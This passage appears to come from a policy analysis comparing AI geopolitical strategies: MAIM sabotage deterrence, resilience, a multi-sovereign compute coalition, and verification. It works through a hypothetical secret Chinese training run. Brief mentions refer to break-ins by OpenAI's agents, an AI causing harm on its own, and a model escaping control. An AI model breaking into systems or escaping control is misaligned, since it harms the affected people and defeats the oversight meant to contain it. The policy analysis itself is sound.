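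Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different problem in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The threat of sabotage may not deter a government, because it would lose its project whether it stopped the work itself or suffered sabotage. Racing might therefore seem worth a try.

Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 100 and would spend 20 on the attempt. If sabotage would destroy only the project, racing is worthwhile as long as the chance of sabotage is below 80 percent. If sabotage would also bring 80 in other damage from its rivals, a chance of about 44 percent is enough to deter it. Harsher threats can make up for unreliable sabotage, but they also bring the two sides closer to war.

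Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the most alarming methods. If it refused all talks and fortified its data centres, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would keep racing regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response.

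But Mazarr points out that a country might reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, and could then prevent the attack. This gives a determined racer a reason to move faster and more secretly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Projects could become that resistant without any hostile intent, since companies have good reasons to protect their models from theft.

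The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. The RAND commentary calls threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits the bid for dominance, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. Such a change might help a government justify sabotage to its allies, but the country under attack would still decide how to respond.

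### Whether superintelligence could end nuclear deterrence

Much of the fear behind MAIM is that the first country with superintelligence could disarm every rival. In a 2025 collection that RAND published with Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make this possible. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, using a plan it could never test in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Building a perfect missile defence would be as hard as carrying out such a strike.

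If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country could fall far behind in AI and still be safe from invasion. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine societies from within. Sabotaging a rival government's data centre would do little to reduce either danger. His argument is less reassuring for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

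Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects a rival to disarm it may still attack. He describes three ways to avert such an attack:

- A state can protect its AI sites, so that an attack looks likely to fail.
- It can threaten to retaliate, so that an attack looks too costly.
- It can offer openness or shared technology, so that its rival has more to lose by attacking.

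Threats to retaliate are least credible against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone tracing the sabotage. Staying anonymous may suit the saboteur, but the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would rely mainly on protection and reassurance. His essay describes four things that the US government should do:

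- It would formally promise not to attack China's AI programme, and seek the same promise in return. The two countries would also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.
- It would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, on accidents in which people lose control of a system, and on the source of attacks. Mazarr thinks this will become more important than intelligence on foreign armies.
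- It would keep investing in AI and its uses, so that it never had to fear a sudden defeat.
- It would make the whole country more resilient. This includes dispersing and defending data centres, protecting power grids and computer networks, training the public, and preparing essential services to keep running when some of their systems fail.

He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium", and it centres on resilience as MAIM centres on deterrence. In his view, MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. The nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make the first strike a normal tool of policy. He wants both countries to keep enough ability to retaliate that neither could expect to attack and go unpunished.

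Mazarr expects superintelligence to bring a series of separate emergencies, such as a new pathogen, a cyberattack on essential services or an AI that causes harm on its own. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents fit that forecast. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks would come from a great power, so threatening China's data centres would not prevent most of them. Better cyber defences and stronger public health services would help regardless of who or what caused the emergency.

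The main limitation of Mazarr's proposal is that it calls for restraint in attacking AI programmes but not in developing AI. If both governments follow his advice to keep up, each gives the other a reason to invest more. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the Perry World House collection, warns that such competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Resilience could reduce the damage from a serious accident but might not prevent the accident.

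Mazarr also relies on slow, uneven progress to keep leaders calm. Sarah Kreps thinks faster development could be more stable, because a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI could give governments more time to misjudge each other. But speed would clear up the uncertainty only if rivals were open about their progress, and competition gives them reasons to hide it. Mazarr's emphasis on intelligence and openness seems a safer answer to her concern than a faster race.

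### Riding out the race

In April 2026, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller published a related strategy, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Leaders whose country can do this are under less pressure to launch their weapons at the first warning, which might be false.

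Rideout's two main proposals are that the United States make its AI companies, data centres and suppliers resilient enough that an attack would not stop their progress, and that it develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. Frelinger and Mueller's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They say their strategy is not a way to win the race or to slow it.

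Rideout therefore depends less on a particular forecast than Mazarr's plan does. The two are not independent, however, since Mazarr and Mueller wrote the critique of MAIM with Rehman. Rideout is also an American strategy, and a poorer country would find the same resilience harder to afford.

Resilience may appeal even to a government that mainly wants to win. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country that loses the initial race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were more resilient. A leader who believed this would have less reason to treat a rival's breakthrough as decisive.

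### Two kinds of resilience

Resilience can lower the incentive for a preventive attack in two ways, and only one of them makes the frightened government feel safer.

Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if a rival's project succeeds, and thinks the project has a 30 percent chance of success. An attack would have a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, so it would prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15 units. If the government expected to lose 10 units from retaliation, it would attack.

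| | Expected loss without an attack | Loss that an attack would prevent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No added resilience** | 30 | 15 | Attack |
| **The frightened state halves the harm it would suffer** | 15 | 7.5 | Wait |
| **The rival halves the chance that an attack would work** | 30 | 7.5 | Wait |

In the second case, the frightened state has protected its nuclear forces, networks and essential services, so a rival's success would hurt it less. In the third, the rival has dispersed and fortified its data centres. The frightened state does not attack, but it is as afraid as before and may look for a more powerful weapon.

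MAIM and the RAND strategies conflict most directly over whether to protect data centres from attack. MAIM would leave them exposed so that rivals could stop a dangerous project, while Mazarr, and Frelinger and Mueller, would protect the AI industry so that nobody was tempted to attack it. If the United States hid and dispersed its chips, China would find it harder both to attack them and to confirm that they were not being used for anything threatening.

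Governments could reduce the conflict by starting with protections that don't conceal new AI projects, such as secure nuclear command systems, spare transformers for power grids and stocks of medical supplies. But if a government expected total destruction, the loss in the example might be 1,000 units instead of 100. Even if resilience halved that loss, an attack would still prevent a loss of 75 units, far more than the loss from retaliation. Deterring an attack would then require much better resilience or less pessimistic leaders.

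### A coalition with its own off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 online forum post, combines MAIM with a bloc. It argues that MAIM alone would leave too much competition in place, because even countries with equally good AI would race to automate their economies and armies, and those that kept people in charge of decisions might fall behind.

The strategy would create a new body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, to gather most of the advanced chips into a few closely monitored sites and supervise the development of safe AI there. Members would use the AI systems for approved purposes and share any technology that came from them. Quotas would reflect population and need, so that today's leaders would not keep their advantage forever. As trust grew, members would regain control of some of the chips.

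Any willing country could join the coalition. The author suggests starting with Europe's largest economies, or just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, then adding countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. Ideally, the United States and China would join. A coalition without them could still bargain over its part of the chip supply chain, but the author warns against building one so strong that it would rather press its advantage and shut others out.

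The early organisation would borrow from the European Coal and Steel Community. Its powerful executive could decide quickly, but member governments would check it and a parliament could dismiss it. The executive could restrict a member's access to AI for minor violations, or to computing power for the most serious ones. Harsher penalties would need the support of more members.

Members would keep separate powers to halt the organisation itself:

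- A sufficiently large minority could impose a pause in AI development even if the organisation opposed it.
- A minority could use remote switches to turn off chips. The author suggests a threshold of about 30 percent, though it could be higher, perhaps above half.
- In extreme cases, a state could attack a data centre by itself. The organisation would put its sites far from cities to limit the number of deaths.

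In a body of 20 members, six could switch off a dangerous project even if the other 14 wanted to protect it. The low threshold makes it hard for a large group to take over the organisation. But it could undermine the rule that severe penalties need broad support, because a minority that lost a vote on sanctions might try to switch off the same chips instead. Six members could also misuse the switches in a trade dispute.

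Establishing this system would involve much more coercion than its open membership suggests. The author wants European states to announce that they might act against any country that developed very advanced AI outside a cooperative system. They could begin with market restrictions, then move to cyberattacks, sabotage and eventually missile strikes, even against the United States. France and Britain would strengthen their nuclear forces to deter retaliation. The author calls this a warning and not a threat, but an American president would be unlikely to see the difference. The Coal and Steel Community began with voluntary membership and American protection, so it offers little evidence that countries would join under such pressure.

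The author also expects a country with AGI to need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage. If so, other states would have time to negotiate, and an early strike would be harder to justify as self-defence.

The strategy has had very little outside review. Its author thanks three people for feedback and has invited comments on a longer draft. The author is still unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. Its proposal to let members halt a shared project deserves attention even from people who reject the plan to pressure others into joining.

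The three approaches answer the six questions as follows.

| | MAIM | Resilience | Multi-sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is in the core?** | States that can spy on and sabotage their rivals | The United States, ideally with matching promises from China | Any willing states, perhaps starting in Europe |
| **What does it rest on?** | The threat of sabotage | Defences, and promises in Mazarr's version | Shared control of chips and the threat of force |
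| **What is phased?** | Sabotage, then inspections | Confidence-building measures | Membership, and later control of chips |
| **What triggers the next stage?** | Signs of an intelligence recursion | Left open | Growing alarm at first, and later growing trust |
| **What do outsiders get?** | No stated offer | No stated offer | A chance to join, with threats if they race |
| **What happens on defection?** | Sabotage, then perhaps missile strikes | Defence, and retaliation after an attack | Loss of AI or chips, then perhaps missile strikes |

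### A secret training run

Strategists have imagined crises in which these designs would matter. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's designers describe a scenario in which Beijing takes the lead and comes close to AI that can improve itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which American intelligence learns of a $200 billion Chinese AGI programme, though real evidence would probably be less clear.

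Suppose American analysts notice an undeclared industrial site in China where an AI training run has been under way for 20 days. The site uses about 280 megawatts, enough to run and cool 200,000 H100 chips. On the assumptions in MIRI's paper, that many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days.

The analysts had put the chance of a secret bid for superintelligence at 10 percent. They think a dangerous project is four times as likely as an innocent one to look like this, which raises the chance to 31 percent. A second independent report of the same quality would raise it to 64 percent, and a third to 88 percent. If each new report takes three weeks, the second arrives on day 41 and the third on day 62, four days after the run ends.

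Under MAIM, the United States acts alone, on its own intelligence. It first warns China and asks to see the site. China says the site belongs to an ordinary cloud company and refuses, perhaps because the building also contains military secrets. On day 41, the United States launches a covert cyberattack. If the computers have no outside connection, the attack fails, and the president has 17 days to decide whether to order a missile strike on a site that has a 36 percent chance of being innocent. After that, China could copy the finished model to other places, and destroying the building would achieve much less.

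Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that one training run does not complete an intelligence recursion, so Washington might still have months. That would reduce the pressure only if analysts could follow what the finished model was doing.

Under Mazarr's approach, the United States keeps its promise not to attack. It asks Beijing for an explanation, perhaps through the planned incident channel, and looks for more evidence. Under either RAND strategy, it also checks its nuclear command systems, repairs weaknesses in its networks and speeds up work on defences. These precautions are sensible at 31 percent and do little harm if the site turns out to be benign, so Washington doesn't have to wait for the third report to take them.

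The precautions may not be enough. The model might escape control or give China an advantage that American defences could not offset. China might also see the activity around American nuclear forces as preparation for an attack. The United States could explain its precautions in advance, but that would help only if China believed the explanation.

Under the multi-sovereign strategy, the response depends on whether China has joined. If it has, nobody needs to prove what the model is for, because running so many chips outside the shared sites is already a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal report sought the same clarity about nuclear plants. The organisation could cut China's access to advanced AI, and a large enough minority of members could switch off the chips. If China had built or smuggled chips without off switches, some members might consider missile strikes.

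A vote offers some protection against mistakes. If each of the 20 members had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging an innocent site to be dangerous, and judged independently, the chance that at least six would make the mistake would be about 1 percent. In practice, most would rely on the same few intelligence services, so the risk could be much closer to 10 percent.

The right to act alone removes much of this protection. If three members had suitable missiles, the chance that at least one would misjudge the site would be 27 percent. Each additional state that could attack would add another chance of error, though an error would not always lead to an attack. If China had not joined, the coalition would be left with economic pressure, sabotage and force, much like the United States under MAIM but with more governments able to start a war.

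### Telling dangerous AI from ordinary AI

Washington could choose more easily if it could tell what the site was for. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart and checking them would expose a country's secrets. The collection's editors say the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit AGI.

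Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might use special hardware, particular safety procedures or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join because governments might pay more for approved systems, help with the cost of compliance and exclude companies that refused. The cartel would be a bloc with narrow duties and could begin without a universal treaty.

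The cartel's standards would be least useful for a general-purpose model, which might be used both for medical research and for planning cyberattacks. A government with a secret project would also have no reason to label it honestly. But if the operators of most ordinary data centres could prove what their facilities were for, fewer would look suspicious.

In the example, suppose the standards made innocent sites half as likely to look dangerous. Each report would then be twice as strong as evidence, and two would be enough to raise the chance from 10 to 88 percent. Washington would reach that figure on day 41, leaving Beijing 17 days to stop the run or let inspectors in.
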